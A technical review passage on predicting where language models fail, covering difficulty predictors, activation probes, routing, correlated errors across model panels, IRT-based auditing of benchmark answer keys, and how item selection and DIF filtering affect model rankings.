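Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, predict difficulty from features that people can read. They fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 3,811 to 5,000 language models on three benchmarks. They then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of easy and hard questions, with the reference answers, and asked it to explain the difference in difficulty. Another model marked which questions matched each proposed explanation, and a linear regression predicted difficulty from these marks. The table gives R² on new questions from the same benchmark. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than predicting the average difficulty for every question.

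| Predictor | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (logic tasks) | WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown ten examples | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown ten examples | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Text helps predict difficulty on some benchmarks and barely helps on others. Asking a strong model how hard a question looks is an unreliable substitute for training on response data. The explanations also contain information that RoBERTa misses. Adding them to RoBERTa raised R² from 0.36 to 0.47 on GSM8K, but by only 0.01 on the logic tasks.

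Most of the explanations describe the work a question requires. About half of the GSM8K questions need several steps of bookkeeping in which each result is used in the next step, and these questions are harder by 1.5 on the Rasch scale. Another explanation, that the reference answer is wrong, applies to 1% of the questions but adds 3.7 to their difficulty. A monitor can't use this explanation for new questions because it has no reference answer. This explanation alone accounts for about 4% of the variance in difficulty, so the GSM8K result slightly overstates how well a monitor could predict the difficulty of new questions.

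To test whether the explanations describe causes, Cui, Debelak and colleagues had a language model edit questions so that they matched an explanation or stopped matching it, then ran 16 or 17 smaller models on both versions. Edits meant to make questions harder lowered accuracy by 15 points on GSM8K and 24 on the logic tasks, and edits meant to make them easier raised it by 32 and 29 points. This is good evidence that at least some of the features affect accuracy. The gains from the easier versions may be exaggerated, because the models' accuracy on the original questions was very low and almost any rewriting might have helped. Testing the models on neutral rewrites of the same questions would measure how much of the gain comes from rewriting alone.

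### Which label to train on

A predictor can be trained to estimate how hard people find a question, how many models fail it, or how often the focal model succeeds. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared human difficulty and the model's own success rate as targets, using problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) whose IRT difficulty comes from students' results. They sampled 50 answers per problem from small Qwen models and 5 from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort. They trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table shows rank correlations on new problems for these probes and for a baseline that uses only the question's words.

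| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words | Own success: probe | Own success: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is much easier to predict than the model's own success rate, whether from activations or from the question's words. The probe on activations beats prediction from the words by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success rate, so activations add more for the latter.

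The correlation with GPT-OSS's own success falls from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning increases, while human difficulty remains just as easy to read. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the signal about the model's own success becomes harder to extract. Part of the fall probably comes from the label, a success rate over five samples that can take only six values. At high reasoning the model solves 84% of the problems by majority vote, up from 60% at low reasoning, so many problems must share the top value, which leaves less variation to predict.

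Their other measure gives weaker evidence of a decline than the average suggests. For predicting whether a majority vote of five answers would be right, the average AUROC on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high. Most of that drop comes from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, of which the model failed only 2 at high reasoning. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. The AMC problems give better evidence of a decline, from 0.79 to 0.69 on nearly 3,000 test problems.

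Training on the model's own results is still better for catching errors than training on human difficulty. At every level of reasoning, the probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its AMC failures better than the problems' measured difficulty for students did. GPT-OSS also writes longer solutions to problems that students find hard, even when it solves them reliably. A monitor trained on human difficulty, or one that relies on solution length, would therefore flag many right answers.

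In the combined formula, the population failure rate is the natural label for b̂ because it averages over many models and can be reused for every focal model. The focal model's own record belongs in m. If the only aim is to predict errors, a single probe trained on whether the focal model answers correctly can replace the whole formula, since it captures difficulty, ability and weaknesses together. But this requires new labels for each model and doesn't show whether a flagged question is hard for everyone. Human difficulty makes most sense as the label when few models are available, or when the goal is to find where models and people differ.

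### New topics and new versions

A random split of one benchmark puts the same kinds of question in the training and test sets, so it is weak evidence of how a monitor will do on new topics. In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) trained a predictor on each of 11 groups of questions and tested it on all 11. The predictor starts from a language model's average success rate and adds a term for how well the model's strengths match the question's text. When tested on the group it was trained on, it ranked questions well by how likely a given language model was to answer them correctly. On other groups, most AUROCs were close to 0.5. These figures are 90th percentiles across language models, so the typical result must have been no better. Ranking language models on a fixed question transferred better, probably because that ranking depends largely on general ability,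 which carries over between topics.

Probes trained on a model's activations have transferred unevenly between datasets. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K and tested them on the harder problems of MATH. Their AUROC was lower than that of probes trained on MATH itself, by 0.05 to 0.08 for three Qwen models that don't reason at length and by 0.15 to 0.31 for the reasoning models. Probes trained on MATH lost little on GSM8K in all but one case, which suggests that it's better to train on the benchmark with the wider range of difficulty. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage over chance when tested on other datasets, while the Gemma and Qwen probes lost all of theirs.

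Updating the focal model mainly puts the monitor's calibration at risk. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that refitting probes after an update changed their AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, but the old thresholds no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate. Those probes enforce safety rules, but a threshold on an error score would be just as exposed to this problem. With some probe designs, the ranking can also get worse. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one kind of probe, trained partway through a model's training, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final model, while another kind fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

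Each new version therefore needs a new set of questions with known answers, though a few hundred are enough to estimate its ability, θ. With 400 questions that the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly, the standard error of θ is about 0.125. The model-specific term takes more work to estimate because the developer may have fixed old weaknesses and introduced new ones. In the meantime, a predictor trained on several models' records can help. Xiao and colleagues found that their predictor worked on model families it hadn't seen, without further training, and recommend recalibrating its probabilities afterwards.

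### What routing gained from the predictions

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to route problems among Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a distilled DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. The router sends each problem to the option with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much a saving is worth. The table shows results on MATH.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost |
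|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Cheapest option that succeeds, with perfect foresight | 95.7% | $6.44 |

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* emphasizes that its router matches the best single option at about 70% lower cost. But choosing medium reasoning for every problem achieves most of that saving without a probe. The router's own contribution is better measured as the 0.7 points of accuracy it adds to that choice for 7% more money, or as its accuracy of 93.1%, which no single option reaches. On GSM8K, the router did no better than always using the small Qwen model, which was already as accurate as any other option. These gains are modest, and the gap between the router and perfect foresight shows that better predictions would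 help.

### What agreement between models is worth

The more other models agree on an answer to the new question, the easier the question probably is. If they agree with one another but not with the focal model, the focal model may have made a model-specific error. Both inferences depend on models seldom making the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tests that assumption on multiple-choice questions. When two models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Choosing models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the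 questions that both missed.

Suppose two models are both right on 70 of 100 questions, both wrong on 15, and only one is right on the other 15. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both miss, they agree on 75 questions and are wrong on 5 of those, or 6.7%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of them, they agree on 79 and are wrong on 9, or 11.4%. Agreement is still good evidence that an answer is right, but a monitor that accepts answers when the models agree would accept nearly twice as many errors.

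Shared errors also weaken a vote, as in the test on Colombian law, where the majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843 and the best single model scored 0.905. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and it beat their average of 0.746 by almost 10 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* therefore goes too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. Using the vote is a good choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best and has no answer key to find out.

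In the same study, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 independent random guesses among four options would include a right one 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore no evidence for the study's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers. Some of the shared failures also came from the questions themselves, since several of the hardest referred to a government resolution that the models had not been given.

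Agreement among a single model's own samples is weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on competition mathematics. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples for a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, barely better than the model's overall error rate of 52%. Some of these confident errors recurred in models from another company. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict. Self-agreement did save computing, as stopping once the samples agreed used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

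### The jury model and its floor

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for how often a whole panel will agree on the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect such errors, so Liu calls their frequency the shared-error floor. The formula uses the panel's average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between the models' errors, and the chance s that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. For M models,

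floor = s^M × E[(1 − p)^M],

where p is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly. It varies from question to question, following a beta distribution with mean a and a spread that matches ρ. The second factor is the chance that all M models fail, and s^M is the chance that they all fail in the same way.

If four models each have an accuracy of 80% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all four fail is 7.0%, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. If two wrong models agree 60% of the time, as on HELM, then s² is about 0.6 and s⁴ is 0.36, so the chance that all four give the same wrong answer is at least 2.5%. All four are right on 64% of questions. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong about 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.14% under independence.

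Liu measured the floor for a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 on seven benchmarks. It was 0.4% on MATH-500 (a subset of MATH), 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The formula's predictions were off by 0.9 percentage points on average. But its inputs come from questions with an answer key, so nobody can calculate the floor for a new field that doesn't have an answer key.

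The measurements only partly support Liu's claim that the floor is near zero in mathematics and higher in science because models share scientific misconceptions. OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, had a floor of 4.0%, higher than GPQA's. Liu attributes the high figure for MMLU-Pro to its ten options forcing wrong answers to coincide, but ten options leave more room for wrong answers to differ than GPQA's four. The panel's majority was also right on only 37% of GPQA questions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was right on 63% of the 48 GPQA questions in Ding's sample. The prompts or the method of extracting answers may have lowered the models' scores, so the science results need repeating.

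The favourable evidence is strongest in mathematics. On MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 85% of problems and right on 99.5% of those. Liu also had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared methods of choosing one. On OlympiadBench, the answer the panel favoured was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for Qwen's most common answer. On MATH-500, the panel did at least as well as four models trained to judge solutions, choosing correctly 96.6% of the time compared with their 92.8% to 95.6%. In programming, where agreement means that programs produce the same outputs, solutions passed the hidden tests 95% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 53% when it split.

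Some of the panel's advantage over repeated sampling could come from including models stronger than Qwen. When Liu compared panels of equal size and accuracy, different models still beat one model sampled repeatedly by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024. This gap is only four or five problems out of 30, but it is consistent with the measured error correlations, which were 0.68 between samples of one model and 0.47 between models from different families.

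### Discounting correlated judges

If some models tend to err together, their agreement should perhaps count for less. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, study this for language models that judge which of two responses is better. They convert n judges with an average error correlation r into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4. The equivalent number of independent judges describes how precise an average over the judges is, but it is a bad way to choose a panel, because the majority vote of the three strong models was right 93% of the time and that of the ten weaker judges was right 60% of the time.

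When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between strong judges barely changed. This doesn't show that the strong judges share misconceptions beyond difficulty, because difficulty was measured by the weaker judges' errors. Those errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the strong judges' errors, so adjusting for them could hardly have changed the result. The strong judges may share a different kind of difficulty, and some of their joint errors may be due to wrong labels.

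Their correction, CorrFilter, ranks decisions by the number of judges in the majority divided by the square root of the sum of all entries in those judges' error-correlation matrix. For k judges with equal correlations of r, the score is

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

CorrFilter gives more weight to four independent judges (a score of 2) than to eight judges with a correlation of 0.5 (a score of 1.33). Estimating the correlations takes perhaps 100 questions with trusted labels.

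The idea is reasonable, but the results are poor. Hossain and colleagues compared the accuracy of the methods when each kept the same number of decisions. With weakly shared errors in 5% of the labels, CorrFilter reached 97.6%, while a simple rule requiring at least three quarters of the judges to agree reached 98.0%. When a subgroup of judges failed together on 20% of the items, CorrFilter was 3.3 points worse than the simple rule. It also did not beat a plain majority vote on any of eight factuality datasets. They left out the test it was designed for, in which most judges fail together, because the two conditions were not comparable. One possible reason for the poor results is that correlated judges can also be the most accurate ones, so the correction discounts good evidence along with redundant evidence. For now, error correlations are more useful for warning that judges may fail together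 than for weighting their votes.

### Why majority answers make a poor key for IRT

*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes using the majority vote of eleven language models as an approximation to the truth. If we then fit an IRT model with the majority answers as the key, any mistake the models share will count as evidence of their ability.

Suppose most models in a pool share a misconception that affects 15 of 100 equally hard questions, and the majority answer is right on the other 85. Model Y has the misconception, but model X doesn't.

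| | Right answers by the true key | Ability | Right answers by the majority key | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 15 + 75 = 90 | 2.2 | 0 + 75 = 75 | 1.1 |
| Model Y | 0 + 75 = 75 | 1.1 | 15 + 75 = 90 | 2.2 |

The estimated abilities of X and Y swap. A monitor trained on the majority key would learn that X has a model-specific weakness on exactly the 15 questions where it is better than the rest, and would treat Y's errors on those questions as safe. The response matrix records only which models agree with each other, so adding more models with the same misconception would make the result look more certain. Using a single model's answers as the key causes the same problem on a smaller scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that this inflates the scores of models less accurate than the one used as the key and lowers the scores of more accurate ones.

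More elaborate methods estimate the answer key and the abilities together. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, start from the majority vote, estimate abilities and difficulties, use these to reweight the votes, and repeat. On most of six datasets labelled by people, the estimates closely matched those from a fit with the true key. But with two possible labels, the one- and two-parameter models fit equally well if every label flips and every ability and difficulty changes sign, so only the initial majority vote determines which solution the method reaches. That vote is a safe start when people err independently, but not when language models share misconceptions. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates each language model's reliability without a key by assuming that wrong answers spread evenly over the alternatives,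 which the HELM results contradict.

A small sample of questions with known correct answers is the best protection. It should include questions on which all the models agree, since nothing else can reveal shared mistakes. If a researcher checks 300 randomly chosen unanimous answers and finds no errors, the error rate among such answers is probably below 1%.

### Abstaining, routing and auditing

To decide when a system should abstain, the user needs an estimated probability of error that is accurate near the abstention threshold. Any signal that improves this estimate is worth including, whatever its source. A probe trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly is a good start, and agreement with models from other families helps in mathematics and programming. The final check is the error rate among accepted answers on the topics users ask about.

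For routing, predicted difficulty and ability are usually enough to decide when to pay for a stronger model. Training a model-specific term for each of several similar models will often improve routing too little to justify the labelling. Any router should beat the best fixed choice of model at the same cost, as the results on MATH illustrate.

An auditor who wants to know where one model is unusually weak should use questions with a trusted answer key, difficulty estimates from unrelated models, and repeated runs. A probe trained on the model's own success is less suitable, because its score doesn't separate the model's weaknesses from question difficulty. Majority answers are the worst choice of answer key for this purpose. If there is no key, the auditor will learn more by paying experts to answer a few hundred questions than by adding models to the panel.

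## Building benchmarks that show where models differ

To show where one model is unusually weak, a benchmark needs a correct answer key and enough questions on which comparable models get different results. Most benchmark builders aim for a stable ranking. These aims can conflict, because an item that reveals an unusual failure often looks bad to a builder who wants every item to agree with the ranking. The conflict can arise when builders check the answer key, select items, test them for differential item functioning (DIF) and score the models.

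### Auditing the answer key

Stronger models should answer a sound question correctly at least as often as weaker ones. If the answer key is wrong, this pattern tends to reverse, because models that find the true answer are marked wrong. Benchmark builders can check for this by correlating, across models, success on each question with the score on the rest of the benchmark. A clearly negative correlation suggests that the answer key may be wrong.

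In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show that correlations between items can help find faulty questions. If a model's total score captures everything its answers reveal about its ability, the Rasch model holds and no two items can correlate negatively across models. They ranked the items of nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other items, using answers from 40 to 91 models, and reviewers with relevant expertise read the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of those items were flawed. In a Thai exam, for example, scanning software had misread a numeral seven as a three. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed.

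The fault can also lie in the program that grades the answers. One GSM8K question asks for a price in dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had some fault, and about 28 of those had a grading fault. Grading faults are easy to mistake for model-specific failures because they can recur on every run and affect only models that write their answers in a certain way. The effect on rankings can be large. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. An auditor therefore needs to read the models' answers as well as the questions.

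Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling d to the 3PL:

P(right answer) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model gives the answer in the key, so it should be close to 1. Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities from items that behave normally. Then they fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1, so the curve can't fall much as ability rises, and once with d fixed at 0, so it has to fall towards zero. They flag the item if the falling curve makes the models' answers more probable than the other curve does.

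Suppose 4 of 10 weak models and 1 of 10 strong models match the answer key. The falling curve can fit both rates, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.499 per model. The other curve fits best when it is flat at 0.25, which gives −0.562. The falling curve fits better by 0.063, so the item is suspicious.

Land and Bikel applied this test to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses to a prompt is best, and three contain multiple-choice questions on science or mathematics. GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against the answer key and judged whether the key was right, wrong or a matter of taste. Excluding matters of taste, it judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items.

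The test flagged 874 items. The answer key was wrong or a matter of taste for 81% of these, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. But there are more than 18,000 unflagged items, so they contain roughly 550 faults, compared with about 700 among the flagged ones. An auditor who read only the flagged items would miss over 40% of the faults.

Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models answer differently from the key is much simpler than the IRT test and works nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. The IRT test also needs a large pool of models. Its precision over the first 100 items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with 7. For a benchmark builder with few models, the simpler count is probably good enough.

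Benchmark builders should read the items that every model fails before dropping them. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every generative model rejected the answer key. They inspected these by hand and judged that 22 had a wrong key and 5 were matters of taste.

### When the key is right and the strong models are wrong

None of these statistics can distinguish a wrong answer key from a real failure that strong models share. Suppose the key for a four-option question marks A as correct, and 100 models answer as follows.

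| | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weaker models | 14 | 13 | 23 |
| 50 stronger models | 4 | 43 | 3 |

If the true answer is B, the answer key is wrong and most of the strong models answered correctly. If the true answer is A, then B is a plausible mistake that only fairly knowledgeable models make, and the item shows a failure specific to strong models. The table is the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated from it can distinguish them.

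GPQA seems to contain such questions. The test flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA items, and Land and Bikel count all six as false alarms because experts wrote the questions and two other experts had to answer each one correctly. They suggest that weaker models guess on these questions while stronger ones settle on a plausible wrong option. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not recheck the six answer keys, so some of the keys could be wrong.

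The same problem affects the 95% figure. GPT-5.4 is a strong model too, so it could share a misconception with the others and call a correct key wrong. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models barely changed the order of suspicion, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a shared misconception. More reassuringly, they personally read all the items with the strongest signals, except those in GPQA. They describe the flagged items as a review queue.

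Even a human reviewer may discard a prompt that exposes a real failure. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asks in heavy slang for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. The benchmark rewards models for avoiding the negative stereotype. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and scored better than models that understood the request. Truong and colleagues class the prompt as ambiguous, which is fair if the aim is to rank models by safety. But a model that understands the slang and writes the stereotype has failed in the way the benchmark is meant to detect. An auditor looking for failures should keep the prompt and add a version in plain English.

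A subject expert should therefore read every flagged item before anyone removes it. It would help if reviewers answered the question before seeing the key or the models' choices, so that agreement among strong models didn't sway them. If they can't reach a verdict, the builder can leave the item out of the total score but still publish it with a note. Deleting flagged items automatically would remove real failures of strong models along with the wrong keys, which would make those models look more reliable than they are.

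Items with a wrong key are also worth keeping because they can help detect models that were trained on the benchmark's data or tuned too closely to the benchmark. We have little reason to expect a model that has never seen the key to match its mistakes. On the benchmarks that compare responses, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the keys that the test had flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel consider this consistent with such training or tuning, but the model could instead have learned the same rule of thumb that produced the wrong keys.

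### Selecting informative items

Running a whole benchmark is expensive, so builders often look for a smaller set of items that measures ability almost as well. IRT gives a formula for how much an item helps. Under the 2PL, the information that an item provides about a model of ability θ is

I(θ) = a² × P(1 − P),

where P is the model's chance of a right answer. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items with an information of 0.25 each therefore give a standard error of 0.2.

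An item gives the most information about a model when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. If the item's discrimination is high, the information falls quickly on either side of that point. With a discrimination of 2, the information is 1 for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty, but only 0.01 for a model whose ability is 3 units lower. With a discrimination of 1, the corresponding values are 0.25 and 0.045. Therefore, no single small set of items is best for every model.

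Adaptive testing solves this by choosing the items separately for each model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use the following procedure:

1. Estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from other models' answers.
2. Give the new model the item with the highest information at a starting guess of its ability.
3. Re-estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
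4. Give it the unused item with the highest information at the new estimate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

They estimated the item parameters from 102 models and tested the method on six other models at many stages of their training. To judge it, they checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 10 items, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for plain accuracy on 10 random items. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places. Adaptive testing therefore helps the ranking most when the test is very short. It also made scores steadier from one stage of training to the next. With 100 items, they fluctuated less than a third as much as plain accuracy on random items.

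The benefit of adaptive item selection also depends on the benchmark. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares how widely discrimination varies within six safety benchmarks. In WMDP-Bio, SafetyBench and AIR-Bench, most items discriminate weakly and a few discriminate very sharply, so adaptive selection should help most there. Items in SimpleSafety are more alike, so random selection should do nearly as well.

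Choosing items by discrimination alone can fail badly. *Lost in Benchmarks?* compared several ways of selecting 1,000 items from 11 benchmarks. The most discriminating items gave all the strong models the same score, because those items separate strong models from weak ones and every strong model passes them. When items were selected by information instead, the order of the strong models had a Kendall correlation of 0.90 with rankings based on human preferences, compared with 0.24 for the full set of items. These figures come from only seven models, and correspond to 20 and 13 of the 21 pairs being in the same order as in the human-preference rankings.

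Adaptive testing has two drawbacks for someone who wants to find failures. First, models of different ability answer different items, so they may have few items in common for a direct comparison. Second, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, a new model stronger than all the original models will quickly reach items that none of them solved, and the IRT model can't rank those items by difficulty.

### What the selection leaves out

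If strong and weak models are about equally likely to fail an item, it has low discrimination, even if each model gets the same result on every run. Selecting items for information therefore favours those that agree with the main ranking.

Suppose models X and Y take a 100-item benchmark. They get the same results on 80 general reasoning items, but X always fails at unit conversion and Y always fails at reading tables.

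| Items | Number | Discrimination | Highest information per item | X right | Y right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 80 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 60 | 60 |
| Unit conversion | 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 | 10 |
| Reading tables | 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | | 70 | 70 |

Both models get the same total score, but they differ on 20 items in the full benchmark. Suppose a builder keeps only the 40 most informative items. As long as the general items are within about 2.6 units of the models' ability, each provides more information than any item on unit conversion or tables, so all 40 will be general items. X and Y will get identical results on every one. The short benchmark will measure their shared ability well but won't show either weakness.

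The usual test of a short benchmark would not reveal the loss. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) judges subsets of 100 items partly by how well they reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of models. Its method had a perfect rank correlation on five benchmarks. In the example, the 40 general items would also pass such a test, since X and Y are tied on both versions. The correlation also depends on which models are used to select the items. On MATH, it fell to 0.753 or 0.720 with other sets of models.

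Preferring discriminating items helps avoid mislabelled questions. Hofmann and colleagues found that an adaptive test of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 for a random selection. But the procedure also avoids questions that reveal unusual failures, because in both cases the results don't follow the models' overall ranking. It makes more sense to check the answer keys first and then decide which of the remaining weakly discriminating items to keep.

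One remedy is to fix the number of items from each topic and then choose the most informative items within each topic. If the builder in the example reserved four of the 40 places for unit conversion and four for tables, the short benchmark would show the opposite failures. This works only for topics that the builder thought of in advance.

Another remedy is to keep a separate set of items on which models disagree. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to find them by counting the pairs of models that each item separates. If k of 12 models pass an item, it separates k × (12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs. An item that only one model fails separates 11 pairs, but dropping every item with a pass rate above 90% would remove it. On a benchmark of Indian financial regulation, the average item separated 22.9% of the pairs.

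Counting the pairs of models that an item separates doesn't favour unusual failures. If the six strongest of 12 models pass an item and the six weakest fail it, the item separates 36 pairs, the most possible, but only repeats the ranking. It would be better to count only pairs of models with nearly equal total scores. If the 12 models form six such pairs, first with second, third with fourth, and so on, an item that only one model in each pair passes separates all six pairs, while the item that splits the strong half from the weak half separates none.

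Some of these disagreements will be due to chance, so the builder should rerun the models and keep the items on which the split recurs. The builder should also check the answers for habits unrelated to skill. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from bAbI Task 15, a set of simple deduction puzzles about which animal another animal fears. When the researchers grouped the items by which models tended to pass them, the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all the "wolf" items fell into another. Models seem to differ partly in which animal they tend to name, and a set of items chosen for disagreement could easily fill up with items that reflect this habit.

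The builder should not use accuracy on the disagreement set to rank the models that helped choose it. If exactly one of X and Y answers each item correctly, their scores must add up to 100%, however capable they are.

### Close rankings depend on the choice of items

Zheng and Yang studied what happens to the model ranking when researchers remove the items that DIF analysis flags as favouring one model family, in the hope of making the test fairer. They used published answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks.

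They sorted models into five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) by name, and divided the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. In one half, they fitted

log-odds of a right answer = ability term + item easiness + family effect.

Zheng and Yang's ability term combines between 8 and 128 abilities, which they estimated without using the family labels. An item's DIF is the gap between its largest and smallest family effects. They used the models from half of the uploader accounts to choose items, keeping the half with the least DIF within each subject and level of easiness. They weighted these items so that every subject and level counted as much as before. They then scored the models from the other accounts on these items and repeated the process with the two halves swapped, so no model was scored on items chosen using models from the same uploader.

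The main comparison uses near-tied pairs, which are models from different families and accounts whose scores on the full test differ by at most one percentage point. Any shorter test will reverse the order of some pairs, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items from each subject and level.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, full and low-DIF | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by low-DIF items | Reversed by random items (median) |
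|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall ranking hardly depends on the choice of items. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed. But for near-tied pairs on MMLU-Pro, the order on the full benchmark predicts the order on the low-DIF items only slightly better than chance.

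Random selection does less damage because the items it drops favour different families about equally. Removing high-DIF items can shift a whole family's scores in one direction. With those items removed, Gemma models gained an average of 2.04 points on MMLU, enough to reverse a gap of less than one point. They lost 0.51 points on HellaSwag, and no family gained on every benchmark.

WinoGrande showed no excess of reversals, although its family effects recurred in both halves of the accounts, as they did on the other benchmarks. With 1,267 items, it is the smallest of the five benchmarks, and using only a random half of its items reverses the order of about a third of near-tied pairs. Family effects can therefore be repeatable without making close rankings even less stable.

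The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. When Zheng and Yang replaced their approximate ability estimates with a direct fit of multidimensional IRT, the excess over random subsets fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, though it remained significant on all four benchmarks. Near-tied models of the same family also reversed order about 10 points more often than expected from random subsets on each benchmark. Part of the main effect therefore comes from changes in the mix of items that are unrelated to differences between families.

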